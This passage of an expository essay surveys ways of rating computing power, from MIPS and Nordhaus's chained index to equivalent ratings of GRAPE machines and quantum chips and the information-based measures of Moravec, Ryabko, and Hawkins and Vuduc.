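This definition doesn't specify what an instruction does or how wide its numbers are. Some processors have 200 to 400 different instructions, while others have only 30 to 50 and must execute more instructions to do the same job. If two machines finish the same job in one second, but one executes a million instructions and the other 1.5 million, the machine that executes more gets a rating 50 percent higher.

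Nordhaus objected that MIPS breaks the central rule of index numbers because it has no fixed basket. For computing, a fixed basket would be a set of tasks, timed and priced on every machine. Without one, a higher rating may mean that a machine is faster or only that each of its instructions does less work.

Nordhaus was less critical in 2007, when he wrote that some early MIPS studies were probably the only measures ever to approach the ideal. Those studies weighted instructions by how often they appeared in the records of computer centres. His ideal index would cover everything people use computers for, from addition to playing chess, and weight each task by its cost. The weights would change as the tasks changed. He could not build it because almost no data exist on how much people used computers for each task or what each was worth to them.

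### Chaining one measure to the next

A fixed mix of operations does not suit every period. Knight's mix reflects programs from around 1960 and includes operations, such as floating-point division, that a census clerk in 1890 did not need. Nordhaus therefore used addition time for the earliest machines, then the formulas of Moravec and Knight, then benchmarks. He joined these measures where they overlapped. When the same machines have been rated on two measures, the average ratio between the ratings gives a conversion factor, so the series can continue with the newer measure.

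The 2002 appendix converts Knight's index to UCP with a factor of 22.74, an average that excludes outliers. For many machines, Nordhaus then took the geometric mean of the converted Knight score and the Moravec score. This mean can hide a large disagreement between the two scores, as it does for ENIAC. Its Moravec score is about 5,200, on the version of the formula that fits his table, while its converted Knight score is about 415, a twelvefold difference. The entry in the table is their geometric mean, 1,470.

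Chaining assumes that one conversion factor is good enough for every machine. That is plausible if the machines on either side of a link have a similar balance of arithmetic, memory and input-output, but ENIAC's fast adders and tiny memory gave it a different balance from the machines it was linked to. An error at one link also affects every comparison made across it, so a bad factor in the 1950s would distort every comparison between a mechanical calculator and a modern computer.

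Nordhaus tested the chain directly in 2007. His colleague Ray Fair ran a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer. With these times, Moravec's formula rated the computer 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, and the chained index rated it 410 billion times as powerful. The two figures are close even though the chain spans more than a century, which is good evidence that it has not drifted away from arithmetic speed. The test is weaker evidence about anything else, since it consisted only of additions and multiplications.

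The broader tests Nordhaus compared agreed less well. Two sets of office programs ranked 30 personal computers from 1998 and 1999 in nearly the same order, but performance per dollar grew by 38 percent a year on one and 24 percent on the other (both logarithmic rates). He asked the publishers why and got no explanation. If such a gap lasted ten years, the choice of test would change the result by a factor of four.

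He also considered how the chain might be biased overall. Using a basket of only additions hardly changes the long-run result. Using a modern basket would make progress look even faster, because no machine in 1900 could have done most of the tasks at any price. He concluded that the chain, if anything, understates how far the price of computing has fallen.

Later researchers have had little else to work with. Koomey, Berard and colleagues took most of the performance data in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* from Nordhaus. They used it to study how much computing can be done per kilowatt-hour, and acknowledged that measures of performance have always been controversial.

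The chain is probably adequate for ordinary computers, since an error of a factor of two or three is small next to a trillionfold rise. However, its oldest link would overrate the adder chip. Nordhaus rated some early calculators by dividing their additions per second by 1.77, which was a fair test of an office machine in 1910 because its job was adding. The same calculation gives the adder chip 2.3 × 10¹⁶ UCP, even more than Moravec's formula does.

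## Rating a special machine by the computer that could replace it

The formulas of Knight and Moravec use the times a machine takes for operations such as multiplication, so they don't suit machines that cannot multiply. An alternative is a device's equivalent rating, which is the speed of the general-purpose computer needed to reproduce the device's results, regardless of its individual operations. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rated both machines and brains this way, by the speed and memory of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic them.

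Moravec gave the speeds in MIPS, but for recent computers he took them from benchmark results rather than instruction counts. He explained this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), an exchange with readers of a related essay. When one reader tried to estimate the brain's power by counting signals between nerve cells, Moravec replied that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

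The reverse question is how fast the device itself can run arbitrary programs. An ordinary computer gets about the same answer to both questions, but a specialised one does not:

| Device | Equivalent rating (MIPS) | Speed on arbitrary programs (MIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Adder chip, with every adder supplied with data | 40 billion | 0 |
| Deep Blue | 3 million | about 1,000 |
| Human brain | 100 million | less than 0.000001 |

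The last two rows are Moravec's. The figure on the right is tiny because a person following a program by hand manages less than one instruction per second. For the figure on the left, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. He then multiplied by 100,000, because the brain is about that many times larger than the retina. He admitted that the retina is not typical brain tissue.

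The adder chip's rating of 40 billion MIPS counts one instruction for each of its 4 × 10¹⁶ additions per second. If the chip had to rely on the MI455X's memory, its rating would drop to 1.9 million MIPS, below Deep Blue's. If the adders only count upwards, the rating falls almost to zero, because an ordinary computer could calculate the result from a clock whenever somebody asked for it. The equivalent rating therefore handles pointless counting much better than an operation count does, as long as whoever calculates it looks for the shortest program.

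### Deep Blue and the cost of generality

Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS came from special-purpose chips that processed chess moves. Moravec wrote that the largest supercomputers of 1998, which cost tens of millions of dollars, could do a few million MIPS, so replacing those chips would have taken one of these machines. The rest of Deep Blue was an ordinary computer of about 1,000 MIPS. With the right program it could have played tic-tac-toe, despite Nordhaus's remark, but the chess chips would not have helped.

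Moravec estimated that a general-purpose machine may use ten or more times the resources of one built for the task. By his figures, computer power doubled every 18 months in the 1980s, so ordinary computers could make up a tenfold disadvantage in 3.3 doublings, or about five years. He recalled that robotics researchers spent years building cheap special-purpose supercomputers for vision. Each took about that long to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less money.

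One of those machines, the Connection Machine CM-2, also shows that the reverse question may have no single answer. Its small processors were linked in a grid, and it ran programs well if their data fitted the grid. Moravec spent part of 1992 trying to fit a robot-mapping program onto a CM-2 with 4,096 processors. Communication delays kept the machine to about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop computer.

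It isn't always clear what counts as general-purpose, either. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined the exchange, guessed that one of Deep Blue's 256 chess evaluators would fit on a $20 chip with circuits that software can rewire. If he was right, about $5,000 worth of these chips would have matched Deep Blue at chess, and their owner could have rewired them later for another job.

### How many operations make a force

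In the simulations that astronomers run on GRAPE machines (short for Gravity Pipe), every star pulls on every other, so each step with a million stars needs about 10¹² forces. An ordinary computer, called the host, moves the stars and runs the rest of the program. It sends the positions and masses to the GRAPE hardware, which calculates the total pull on each star:

$$\mathbf{a}_i = \sum_j m_j \frac{\mathbf{r}_{ij}}{(r_{ij}^2 + \epsilon^2)^{3/2}}.$$

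Here $m_j$ is the mass of star $j$, $\mathbf{r}_{ij}$ is the distance and direction from star $i$ to star $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the result finite when two stars nearly touch. In these units, the gravitational constant is 1.

For each pair of stars, this takes 16 additions, subtractions and multiplications, plus the harder step of raising the bracket to the power −3/2. But GRAPE's builders counted 38 FLOP per pair. *A 1.349 Tflops simulation of black holes in a galactic center* (Makino, Fukushige and Koga, 2000) describes this as the convention in recent entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for high-performance computing. *$7.0/Mflops Astrophysical N-Body Simulation with Treecode on GRAPE-5* (Kawai, Fukushige and Makino) takes the count from the 1997 and 1998 entries by Warren, Salmon and colleagues, who used general-purpose computers. Such a computer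 calculates the power in many small steps, which presumably account for the other 22 operations.

The count is therefore an equivalent rating expressed in FLOP. GRAPE-1, the first of the series, calculated forces to an accuracy of about 2 percent using integer adders and lookup tables, but its builders rated it at 240 million FLOP/s. This conversion makes more sense than the one from Bitcoin hashes, because astronomers would use floating-point arithmetic to calculate the same forces on another machine.

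GRAPE-6 also calculates how quickly each force is changing. Its builders added 19 operations for this, which makes 57 per pair. For the 2000 prize, Makino and colleagues used 96 of its chips to simulate three black holes among 786,432 stars. The run took 29.88 hours and included 3.238 × 10⁹ updates of single stars, each of which needed the pull of all the others. The sustained rate was therefore

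$$\frac{3.238 \times 10^{9} \times 786{,}432 \times 57}{107{,}568\ \text{s}} \approx 1.35 \times 10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/s},$$

or 47 percent of the peak, which uses the same 57.

The prize judges accepted ratings of this kind. According to *The GRAPE-4, a Teraflops Stellar Dynamics Computer*, GRAPE-4 won the prize in 1995 with a sustained 112 billion FLOP/s and in 1996 with 332 billion. In *Protein Explorer*, Taiji, Narumi and colleagues (2003) count five prizes by 2001 for GRAPE and a related machine for simulating molecules.

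In their entry for the 1999 prize, Kawai and colleagues rated GRAPE-5 more strictly than the convention required. They used a tree algorithm, which saves work by treating a distant group of stars as a single mass. The version that suited GRAPE-5 calculated 2.90 × 10¹³ forces, which at 38 FLOP each gave a sustained rate of 36.4 billion FLOP/s. But the usual version for a general-purpose computer would have needed only 4.69 × 10¹² forces. They counted only this smaller number, which cut the rate to 5.92 billion FLOP/s and raised the price from about $1.10 to $7 per million FLOP/s.

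Makino and colleagues made no such deduction in 2000, arguing that nobody had yet written a tree algorithm for large parallel computers that was accurate enough for their problem. That was a fair defence, but it means that someone else could have lowered GRAPE-6's rating by writing one.

### A petaflop machine outside the TOP500

In June 2006 the Japanese research institute RIKEN announced MDGRAPE-3, a machine that calculates forces between atoms, mainly to simulate proteins. The press release, RIKEN's *理化学研究所に、日本SGI、インテルが協力 1ペタFLOPSの高速専用コンピュータ・システムを構築* (2006), gave it a peak of one petaFLOP/s. Its 4,808 chips could calculate 27.9 trillion forces per second, and RIKEN counted 36 FLOP for each:

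$$27.9 \times 10^{12} \times 36 \approx 1.004 \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

The machine only just reached one petaFLOP/s, and only because each force was counted as 36 operations. In their design paper three years earlier, Taiji and colleagues had counted about 33 "equivalent operations" for the same force: 17 for the adders, subtractors and multipliers, and 16 for a unit that looks up the hard-to-compute power in a table and refines it. With 33, the finished machine would have had a peak of 0.92 petaFLOP/s. If the lookup unit counted as one operation, the peak would be 0.50 petaFLOP/s.

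MDGRAPE-3 did not appear in the TOP500 because that ranking requires a result on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of equations. RIKEN acknowledged that its machine could not run Linpack and so could not be compared directly with the leader, IBM's BlueGene/L, but pointed out that MDGRAPE-3's peak speed was about three times as high. BlueGene/L was rated at a peak of 360 trillion FLOP/s and had reached 280.6 trillion on Linpack, according to TOP500 (2006). The same rule had excluded GRAPE-4 a decade earlier, although *Hierarchical N-body simulations with auto-tuning for heterogeneous systems* (2011) describes it as the first computer to reach a teraFLOP/s.

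Horst Simon, an editor of the TOP500, was relaxed about the claim. The mailing-list post *MDGrape-3 does 1 Petaflop/s* quotes him as saying, "When we say 1 petaflop, it's just a number." He compared it to running 100 metres in under ten seconds.

In real use the machine ran far below its peak speed. *A 55 TFLOPS simulation of amyloid-forming peptides from yeast prion Sup35* (2006) reports a sustained 55 trillion FLOP/s, 13 percent of the configuration's peak of 415 trillion. The sustained speed was less than a fifth of BlueGene/L's Linpack result, though the two figures come from different tasks. MDGRAPE-3's real advantage was its low cost and power use. The special-purpose part cost about a billion yen to develop, and the whole system drew at most 200 kilowatts.

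GRAPE-1 had a far larger advantage than Moravec's factor of ten. It performed about as well as a Cray supercomputer at one ten-thousandth of the cost, partly because it accepted lower accuracy. Taiji and colleagues credit the simple design. Two earlier teams had put more of the simulation into special hardware, and their machines took too long to build. The GRAPE teams built circuits only to calculate the forces and left the rest to a host computer, so they could finish before ordinary computers caught up.

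### Random quantum circuits

The highest equivalent ratings today belong to quantum computers. These store data in qubits, each of which gives 0 or 1 when measured, with probabilities that depend on earlier operations. In random circuit sampling, a program applies randomly chosen operations to the qubits, then measures them to produce a string of 0s and 1s. The task is to produce many such strings with the right probabilities. The work this takes on an ordinary computer grows roughly exponentially with the size of the circuit.

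In 2019 Google announced that its Sycamore chip had done such a task with 53 qubits in 200 seconds, and estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years, according to *IBM量子计算机19秒完工！超算要跑110年* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In December 2024 Google announced that a newer chip, Willow, had taken under five minutes for a task that would take a supercomputer 10²⁵ years.

The first of these estimates proved too high. Researchers can simulate a circuit by writing it as a network of tables of numbers and multiplying the tables together, and the amount of computation depends enormously on the order of multiplication. They also took advantage of the chip's errors. Most of its output was noise, and experiments of this kind keep only about 0.05 to 0.2 percent of the ideal signal. An ordinary computer that only has to match a 0.2 percent signal can skip nearly all the work of an exact simulation.

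Some early reports of success involved easier comparisons. *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of these methods, notes that a Chinese supercomputer produced a string in 304 seconds, but from circuits that differed from Google's in ways that affect the difficulty. Others later simulated Google's own experiment. *Leapfrogging Sycamore* (2025) reports that 1,432 GPUs did the sampling seven times faster than Sycamore. Ten thousand years is 1.6 billion times as long as 200 seconds, so Sycamore's advantage had shrunk by a factor of about eleven billion without any change to the chip.

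Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, thinks many physicists drew the wrong lesson from this. In his informal poll, fewer than half of his colleagues believed a quantum computer had ever outperformed ordinary ones. He argues that one has, because Google's 2019 experiment is still the only one of the main series that anybody has simulated. The best estimate for simulating a slightly larger Chinese experiment from 2021 is 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, which LineShine could do in under two hours at its Linpack rate. Later experiments are much harder to simulate. A Chinese group used 83 qubits, and the company Quantinuum has since used 98, with fewer errors. Better programs have reduced the computation needed for simulation, but it still grows exponentially.

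This is good evidence for the general claim, but a particular experiment can still have a weakness that its designers missed. In one 70-qubit experiment, IBM's chip produced 2,051 usable strings in 16.1 minutes. In *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (August 2026), Manabe, Gu and Pan calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 strings in 37.3 minutes on 256 NVIDIA H100s. They estimated that matching the chip's imperfect output would take 10.6 minutes, less time than the chip needed.

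They worked along the row of qubits instead of following the circuit forward in time. With 70 layers of operations, the largest table then has 2³⁵ entries. The best order IBM's search had found needed a table of 2⁴³ entries, 256 times as many. IBM responded by joining the ends of the row into a ring and running a new experiment with 64 qubits, which Manabe and colleagues consider infeasible to simulate with this method.

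In September 2026 a team from the company BlueQubit used 61 qubits of another IBM chip to produce a million strings in 19 seconds. The team estimated that reproducing them would take 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, or 110 years on the supercomputer Frontier, according to 凤凰网's *IBM量子处理器仅用19秒完成百万次采样，挑战超级计算机110年任务* (2026). The chip's equivalent rating is therefore

$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{27}}{19\ \text{s}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{25}\ \text{operations per second},$$

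as much as 29 million LineShines.

The same quantum chip would do very badly at the job of the adder chip, which correctly adds 40 million pairs of 32-bit numbers every nanosecond. After 918 two-qubit operations, only about 0.23 percent of the ideal signal was left. If those operations caused all the errors, each one lost about 0.7 percent of the remaining signal. Adding two 32-bit numbers on a quantum computer takes several hundred such operations, so the chip would usually get the sum wrong.

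### What the rating depends on

An equivalent rating depends on the best program anyone has found for the general-purpose computer. The rating can fall when somebody finds a better program. Showing that it is final requires a proof that no better program exists, and such proofs are rare. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) rules out one method for another Google experiment, but such results don't cover methods nobody has thought of. The BlueQubit team warned that better algorithms could shorten its 110-year estimate.

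The most extreme ratings deserve the least trust, because they mostly measure how poorly the replacement computer's known program suits the task. Российская газета's *Квантовый компьютер за 25 микросекунд решил задачу* (2026) reports that a Chinese quantum computer took 25 microseconds for a task that would take the supercomputer El Capitan 10⁴² years. At El Capitan's 10¹⁸ operations per second, this gives the quantum computer an equivalent rating of about 10⁷² operations per second.

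Almost any object would also get an enormous rating if we rated it only by the computer needed to reproduce its behaviour. No computer could track every molecule in a glass of water, but the water isn't computing anything for anyone. Hangleiter therefore requires a device to solve a task that someone has specified in advance, and to be programmable for different inputs. This excludes the glass of water and arguably the adder chip.

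Even then, someone has to check that the device did the task, which is difficult when no other computer can reproduce the result. Quantum researchers test smaller or simpler circuits and extrapolate, or run a circuit forwards and then backwards to see how often the qubits return to their starting state. Hangleiter calls the resulting evidence "a proxy of a proxy" and considers it as strong as the evidence in most physics experiments. GRAPE's builders could check their machine more easily by calculating the same forces on an ordinary computer.

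A high rating also doesn't make a task worth doing. Hangleiter calls random circuit sampling "(nearly) useless", because researchers chose it to be hard for ordinary computers and had no other use for the answers. MDGRAPE-3 has a far lower rating, but chemists wanted its results. A chip with one AI model wired into it would keep its rating, and its operation count, after everyone had stopped using that model.

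## Measuring computation as information

An equivalent rating needs a second computer and the best program for it. Some researchers have tried to do without both by measuring how much information a machine produces. They borrow from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Shannon measured information by surprise. Someone who learns that an event of probability $p$ has happened gains $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a likely event carries little information and a certain one carries none. Entropy is the average surprise over everything that could happen:

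$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Each side of a fair coin has a probability of one half, so either result carries one bit and the entropy is one bit per toss. If a bent coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, heads carries 0.15 bits and tails 3.3, and the entropy is their average weighted by probability, 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. So does a counter that shows 1, 2, 3 and so on, however many digits its display has, because anyone who has seen one number knows the next. If all outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes, so a display that shows 32 random binary digits has an entropy of 32 bits.

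### Compute energy and compute power

In 1976 Moravec applied entropy to a machine's changes of state. Suppose a machine can move from its present state to any of $N$ others, and the move to state $i$ has probability $p_i$ and takes time $t_i$. He defined its compute energy and compute power as

$$CE = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad CP = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{-p_i \log_2 p_i}{t_i}.$$

If all $N$ possible moves are equally likely and each takes time $t$, the compute power is $\log_2 N / t$, in bits per second. Moravec compared compute energy and compute power to the energy and power of a battery. Compute energy covers every state the machine could ever reach, so a machine can be powerful for a moment and still run out of new states. The scores of independent machines add up, and doubling a machine's speed doubles its compute power. A completely predictable machine scores zero on both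 measures.

His worked example was the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI research. In one microsecond it could execute one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. Each such choice carries 5 + 4 + 18 = 27 bits, which gives 27 million bits per second.

Moravec called this an extreme upper bound, because many different sequences of instructions leave the machine in the same state. To correct for this, he assumed that the order of instructions never matters. A million instructions, one second's work, can stand in $10^6!$ different orders, so

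$$27 \times 10^6 - \log_2(10^6!) \approx 27 \times 10^6 - 18.5 \times 10^6 = 8.5 \times 10^6\ \text{bits per second}.$$

The PDP-10's memory held 36 × 2¹⁸ bits, or 9.4 million, so the machine could keep up this rate for 9.4/8.5 = 1.1 seconds. After that, it would only reach states that it could have reached sooner by another route.

The corrected figure depends on measuring over one second. Over a thousandth of a second there are fewer instructions to rearrange, and the same correction leaves 18.5 million bits per second. A factor of two or three hardly matters when comparing a calculator with a supercomputer, but other choices matter far more. Moravec rated the human brain at 40 × 10¹² bits per second, several million times the PDP-10's score, by assuming that each of 40 billion nerve cells can fire or stay silent every millisecond, independently of the others. But he calculated that if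 a processor's 100,000 switching devices could all change independently every 100 nanoseconds, it would score 10¹² bits per second, and the brain would lead by a factor of only 40. He acknowledged that much of the larger gap came from treating the brain and the processor differently.

A more basic problem is that surprise does not require calculation. A device that flips a fair coin a billion times a second has a compute power of a billion bits per second. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) includes a chart that puts the Cray supercomputer at about the same level. On the same chart, a living sponge has roughly a hundred times the compute power of a pocket calculator, although only the calculator can do arithmetic.

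### Ryabko's computer capacity

Ryabko (2010), in *Using Information Theory to Study the Efficiency and Capacity of Computers*, counted possible programs instead of possible states. If a computer can run $N$ different sequences of instructions that each take an hour, it can run about $N^2$ different two-hour sequences, because any one-hour sequence can follow any other. The number grows exponentially with time, and Ryabko defined computer capacity as the rate of growth:

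$$C = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{\log_2 N(T)}{T},$$

where $N(T)$ is the number of sequences that take time $T$. Two instructions count as different if they use different registers or memory cells, even if both are additions.

Nobody could list all the sequences, but Shannon had already solved the equivalent problem for signals of unequal length. If instruction $x$ takes $\tau(x)$ clock cycles, the capacity is $\log_2 X_0$, where $X_0$ is the largest real solution of

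$$\sum_x X^{-\tau(x)} = 1.$$

For a machine with two instructions of one cycle each, this becomes $2/X = 1$, so the capacity is one bit per cycle. If one instruction takes two cycles instead, the equation is $1/X + 1/X^2 = 1$ and the capacity drops to 0.69 bits per cycle.

Rakitskiy and Ryabko (2020), in *Information Theory as a Means of Determining the Main Factors*, worked through a small imaginary computer with eight registers. It can copy one register to another in one cycle, add two registers in two cycles and multiply them in five. Each of these instructions has 8 × 8 = 64 versions. It can also load a number from 16 cells of fast memory in two cycles or from 256 cells of slow memory in seven. The equation is

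$$\frac{64}{X} + \frac{192}{X^2} + \frac{64}{X^5} + \frac{2048}{X^7} = 1,$$

which gives $X_0 = 66.87$ and a capacity of 6.06 bits per cycle.

A designer could raise this score without improving the machine. If she added an instruction that names two registers, takes one cycle and does nothing, the first term would become $128/X$ and the capacity would rise by 16 percent, to 7.02 bits. If she instead removed multiplication from the original machine, the capacity would fall by less than a ten-millionth of a bit. Slow instructions barely affect the capacity because a programmer who only wanted as many different programs as possible would rarely use them. A program that reached full capacity on this machine would multiply about once in 21 million instructions, whereas Knight found that multiplications made up 6 percent of real scientific work.

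Despite this, the measure closely matched a benchmark. In *Application of the Computer Capacity to the Analysis of Processors Evolution*, Ryabko and Rakitskiy (2018) calculated the capacity of six Intel processors from their technical descriptions and compared it with PassMark, a commercial speed test. The i5-6600K scored 16.3 times as high as the oldest processor, a Pentium M, on capacity and 17.0 times as high on PassMark. For the other four, the two ratios differed by at most about 5 percent. More cores and a faster clock account for a factor of 7.2 in the i5-6600K's lead, leaving a factor of 2.27 on capacity and 2.36 on PassMark.

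Six general-purpose processors from one company are an easy test, though, and some of the agreement may be luck. A program can name only 16 of the i5-6600K's 180 internal integer registers, and the chip assigns the others itself. Ryabko and Rakitskiy counted all 180 as if a program could name any of them, so nobody could write most of the sequences they counted.

Their treatment of memory is harder to defend. When they changed the size or delay of the Pentium M's fast and main memory in their equation, by factors from one half to twenty, the processor's calculated capacity stayed the same. They concluded that Intel had little to gain from changing either. But the equation counts all possible programs, and even a machine with very slow memory can run a vast number of programs that rarely use it. Real programs have to fetch their data, and waiting for it often limits their speed.

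Rakitskiy and Ryabko also argued that Intel could have used the measure to see that the Pentium 4 was a dead end. They put its capacity at 39.7 bits per cycle, compared with 42.0 for the older Pentium III. But Intel designed the Pentium 4 to run at a higher clock rate, and a rate only 6 percent higher would have made up the difference, so the lower capacity per cycle would have been weak evidence against the design.

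Capacity, like peak performance, describes what a machine could do. Ryabko also defines efficiency, the counterpart to sustained performance, as the entropy of the instructions a machine actually runs divided by their average duration. An endless loop of the same instruction has an efficiency of zero. Moravec (1988) used the same idea earlier in *Mind Children*, where he treated each instruction as a message.

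### Hawkins and Vuduc's compute-channel capacity

Ryabko's method gives an instruction that adds 4-bit numbers as much credit as one that adds 64-bit numbers. Hawkins and Vuduc criticised it for concentrating on instructions, and measured the data instead. They treat an operation as a communication channel, with inputs $X$ at one end and an output $Y$ at the other. The work done is the mutual information between the two:

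$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the output before anyone has seen the inputs, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. An exact circuit's inputs determine its output, so the second term is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the output. The inputs of a coin-flipping device reveal nothing about the next toss, so the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. Mutual information therefore removes the reward that Moravec's measure gives to pure noise.

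The compute-channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any mixture of inputs can produce:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Multiplying by the number of operations per second turns it into bits per second. An operation can't take in more information than its inputs hold or deliver more than its output holds, so the smaller of the two sets a limit:

$$I_{\max} \approx \min\left(\text{total input bits},\ \text{total output bits}\right).$$

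| Operation | Input bits | Output bits | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 8-bit integers, keep the full product | 16 | 16 | 14.1 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers, keep the last 8 bits | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Compare two 8-bit integers | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply an 8-bit integer by a known zero | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Add two 64-bit integers exactly, keep 64 bits | 128 | 64 | 64 |
| The same addition, with each output bit wrong 5% of the time | 128 | 64 | 46 |

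For the full 8-bit multiplication, the simple limit of 16 bits is slightly too high. Different pairs of inputs can give the same product, as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 do, so the 65,536 possible pairs give only about 17,600 different products. The base-2 logarithm of that number gives a limit of 14.1 bits.

A comparison has two possible answers, so it can carry at most one bit. The measure doesn't account for how a program uses the answer, so it may seem to undervalue comparisons, which a program often depends on more than its additions.

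Multiplying by a known zero earns nothing because the result is certain. Under this rule, chip makers could take no credit for the zeros that their hardware skips. A zero that merely happens to turn up in ordinary data still counts, since nobody knew it was coming. In a comment on *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hawkins argued that if an operation always gives the same output, a programmer could replace it with a constant and lose nothing. (The post itself argues against any single measure for all chips, and proposes a separate model for each type of hardware.)

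An operation count fails most obviously when the hardware is noisy, because it counts wrong answers the same as right ones. If each output bit has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, it carries 0.71 bits of information, so the 64-bit addition keeps 46 of its 64 bits. Even that figure overstates how useful the result is, because the chance that all 64 bits are right is 0.95⁶⁴, or less than 4 percent. In communication, engineers can recover the lost information by adding redundant bits to the message before they send it, but the output of an ordinary adder has no such redundancy. Measuring information also treats every bit alike, although in a floating-point number an error in the last digit is usually harmless and one in the exponent can be disastrous.

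### Number formats and the match with TPP

The measure works best for comparing number formats. If a program stores 4-bit data in 64-bit numbers, each operation has a capacity of 64 bits, but the data carry no more than four. Hawkins argued that the program should not get sixteen times the credit for using the larger format. He would list capacity on a chip's data sheet and use mutual information to describe a program as it runs. Hawkins and Vuduc call the ratio of mutual information to capacity "information efficiency", which corresponds roughly to utilization.

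The same arithmetic applies to the design of number formats. The standard floating-point formats use many bit patterns to mean "not a number", the result of an impossible calculation such as zero divided by zero. In a 6-bit format built by the same rules, with two bits for the exponent and three for the digits, 14 of the 64 patterns would mean this. A random pattern would then carry 5.17 bits instead of 6, or 86 percent of the maximum. In a 64-bit format, the loss is too small to matter. Hawkins and Vuduc point out that most of the newer narrow formats have dropped the duplicate patterns.

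For whole chips, the measure gives values close to Total Processing Performance (TPP), the US export-control rating, which multiplies a chip's peak operation rate by the bit width. An 8-bit multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so it adds 2 × 8 = 16 to TPP. Hawkins and Vuduc's limit is also 16, because the multiplication has two 8-bit inputs and the chip adds the product to a wider running sum. By either measure, the MI455X's 4-bit and 8-bit peaks are nearly equal, at about 160 quadrillion bits per second, although AMD lists the 4-bit rate as twice as high. The ratio between the highest and lowest rates on AMD's list falls from about 8,000 to about 500.

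TPP doesn't exactly match the theoretical limit. It credits a 64-bit multiply-accumulate with 128, but if the chip rounds the result to 64 bits, Hawkins and Vuduc's limit is 64. Hawkins and Vuduc see their theory as justifying what officials had arrived at by trial and error. The theory explains why credit should rise with bit width, but its agreement with TPP isn't evidence that credit rises at the right rate. For multiplication the rate is probably too low, because a multiplier for numbers twice as wide needs roughly four times as much circuitry but gets only twice the credit under both systems. Their paper contains no measurements of real machines that could settle the matter.

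### The adder chip and a plain wire

The adder chip, with its 40 million 32-bit adders, is a harder test, and a wire, which only carries bits from one end to the other, is harder still. The table below gives all scores in bits per second, assuming each wire carries a billion unpredictable bits per second.

| Device | Moravec's compute power | Ryabko's capacity | Hawkins and Vuduc's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
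| Adder chip with unpredictable inputs | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Adder chip that only counts upwards | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A billion wires | 10¹⁸ | 0 | 10¹⁸ |
| A billion coin-flipping circuits | 10¹⁸ | 0 | 0 |

On Moravec's measure, the adder chip's score comes from its inputs. Each adder receives 64 new, unpredictable bits every nanosecond. The addition contributes nothing to the score because the inputs already determine the sum.

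Ryabko's measure gives zero for all these devices because none has more than one instruction. The equation is then $1/X = 1$, so $X$ is 1 and its logarithm is zero. This is the right answer for a wire, but GRAPE, Hollerith's tabulator and every Bitcoin mining chip get the same score. A small change to the hardware would also inflate the score. If each adder could switch between adding and subtracting, it would have two instructions and a capacity of one bit per cycle. The whole chip would go from zero to 4 × 10¹⁶ bits per second, about 24,000 times the i5-6600K's capacity.

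On Hawkins and Vuduc's measure, each addition delivers a 32-bit result. If LineShine gets 64 bits for each floating-point operation, it scores 1.4 × 10²⁰ bits per second, and 110 adder chips would match it. On a plain operation count, 55 would be enough. The measure only doubles the number of chips needed, because LineShine's numbers are twice as wide as the adders'.

When computation is measured as information, wires score almost as high as adders. Hawkins and Vuduc accept this and describe communication as computation that performs an identity operation, one whose output equals its input. They consider this an advantage because engineers could then describe a chip's memory and its arithmetic in the same unit. Moravec made a similar choice when he calculated that a disk feeding new data to the PDP-10 at 6.4 million bits per second would add nearly that much to the computer's compute power.

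If a measure counts copying as much as adding, a chip would score higher with registers in place of its adders. At 11 transistors each, 7.3 billion one-bit registers would fit on a chip of the same size. If each took in a bit and passed it on every nanosecond, the chip would score 7.3 × 10¹⁸ bits per second without doing any arithmetic. That is nearly six times the adder chip's score, and 20 such chips would outscore LineShine.

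None of these chips could get its data fast enough. Hawkins and Vuduc suggest treating memory and processor as successive stages of one channel, so the narrowest stage limits the whole. With the MI455X's memory, the adder chip's score would fall from 1.3 × 10¹⁸ to about 6 × 10¹³.

Measuring from end to end also undercounts useful work. A thousand multiply-accumulates in a row may produce a single 32-bit result. Counting each step separately gives 32,000 bits, while counting the whole calculation as one operation gives at most 32. Hawkins and Vuduc's definition allows either choice without favouring one.

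In Bitcoin mining the choice changes the score enormously. At 32 bits for each addition and logical operation, the network processed about 10²⁶ bits per second in late November. But miners only want to know whether a guess has won. A win had a probability of one in 5.8 × 10²³ and so carried 79 bits, and all the losing guesses between two wins added about 1.4. With 558 seconds between wins, the rate was

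$$\frac{80.4\ \text{bits}}{558\ \text{s}} \approx 0.14\ \text{bits per second}.$$

The two scores for the same machines differ by a factor of nearly 10²⁷.

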